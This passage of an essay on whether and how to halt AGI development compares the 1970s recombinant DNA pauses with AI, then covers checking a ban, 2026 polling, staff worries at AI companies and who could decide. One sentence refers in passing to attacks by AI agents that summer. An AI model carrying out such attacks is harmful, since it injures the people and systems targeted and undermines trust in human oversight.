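| Money | Mostly public grants, no products yet | Mostly public grants | Private investment and tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue |
| Who could do the work | A small number of specialist laboratories | A small number of specialist laboratories | A few leading developers, mainly in the United States and China |
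| How outsiders could check | Colleagues would see published results | The funder could see its own grants | Data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| How the pause ended | Agreed safety conditions | Expert review before funding | No general pause so far |

Both pauses held because researchers lost little by stopping and the people who asked them to stop had influence over them. A biologist who ignored Berg's letter would have risked losing the respect of colleagues, and perhaps a grant, for a result that could wait a few months. AI developers can pay for their own research and could lose customers and investors by waiting. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that this kind of agreement would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. The American funding pause also did not bind private or foreign laboratories, a gap that would matter far more for AGI.

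A ban on AGI should in one respect be easier to check than a ban on certain experiments with bacteria. A few people with ordinary equipment could do a forbidden experiment, whereas a frontier training run needs a data centre and a great deal of electricity. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, and the treaty provided no inspectors to catch it. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a large cluster of AI chips, if governments let them in.

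Neither precedent ended in permanent refusal. The scientists stopped, identified conditions they could accept and started again. This supports a temporary halt with stated conditions, such as the one the signatories want for superintelligence. But the biologists at Asilomar already knew how to build containment and had a fair idea of what evidence would let them relax it. Amodei thinks AI has only recently reached a comparable position. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had, but an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

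### Who may decide

The biologists at Asilomar decided mostly among themselves. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and people who lived near the laboratories had no vote. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents to examine it. The board heard months of evidence from scientists on both sides, then recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions, and the council agreed. The board showed that people outside a field could understand a technical dispute well enough to set conditions on the research.

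The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who thought it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. The summer's attacks by AI agents probably didn't create this opinion, because 63% already held it in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

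Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly may still want AGI eventually, so neither poll shows that people want to refuse it. The Future of Life Institute asked a more relevant question for its 2025 campaign and also found 64% support, in this case for not developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have based this on the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, but many of the other 95% may want only more rules.

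Americans also have little faith in the politicians who would carry out their wishes. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But the day after polling ended, Trump signed an accord with AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its instructions to them as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

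Employees of AI companies know far more about unreleased models than the public does. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Anonymous sources can't show what share of the staff agrees, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Even so, their testimony is a reason for any outside reviewer to interview staff in confidence, although neither the staff nor their executives have a right to decide for everyone else.

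In his November essay, Amodei proposes giving governments the power to block both the release and the internal training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this despite expecting many problems, because he trusts companies even less than governments to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. Pachocki wants companies to meet mandatory safety bars before they continue development, and suggests that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Any of these arrangements would let somebody refuse a particular model, but refusing AGI itself would also require a mandate to consider the total risk across all developers and the power to stop a model that passed its own tests.

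No single government can give that mandate for the world. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked countries in September 2026 for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI (Fortune, 2026), but the UN cannot make a company provide them. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers and could stop much of the work. Almost four-fifths of the world's people live in other countries, and they would bear the risk or lose the benefits without a say in the decision.
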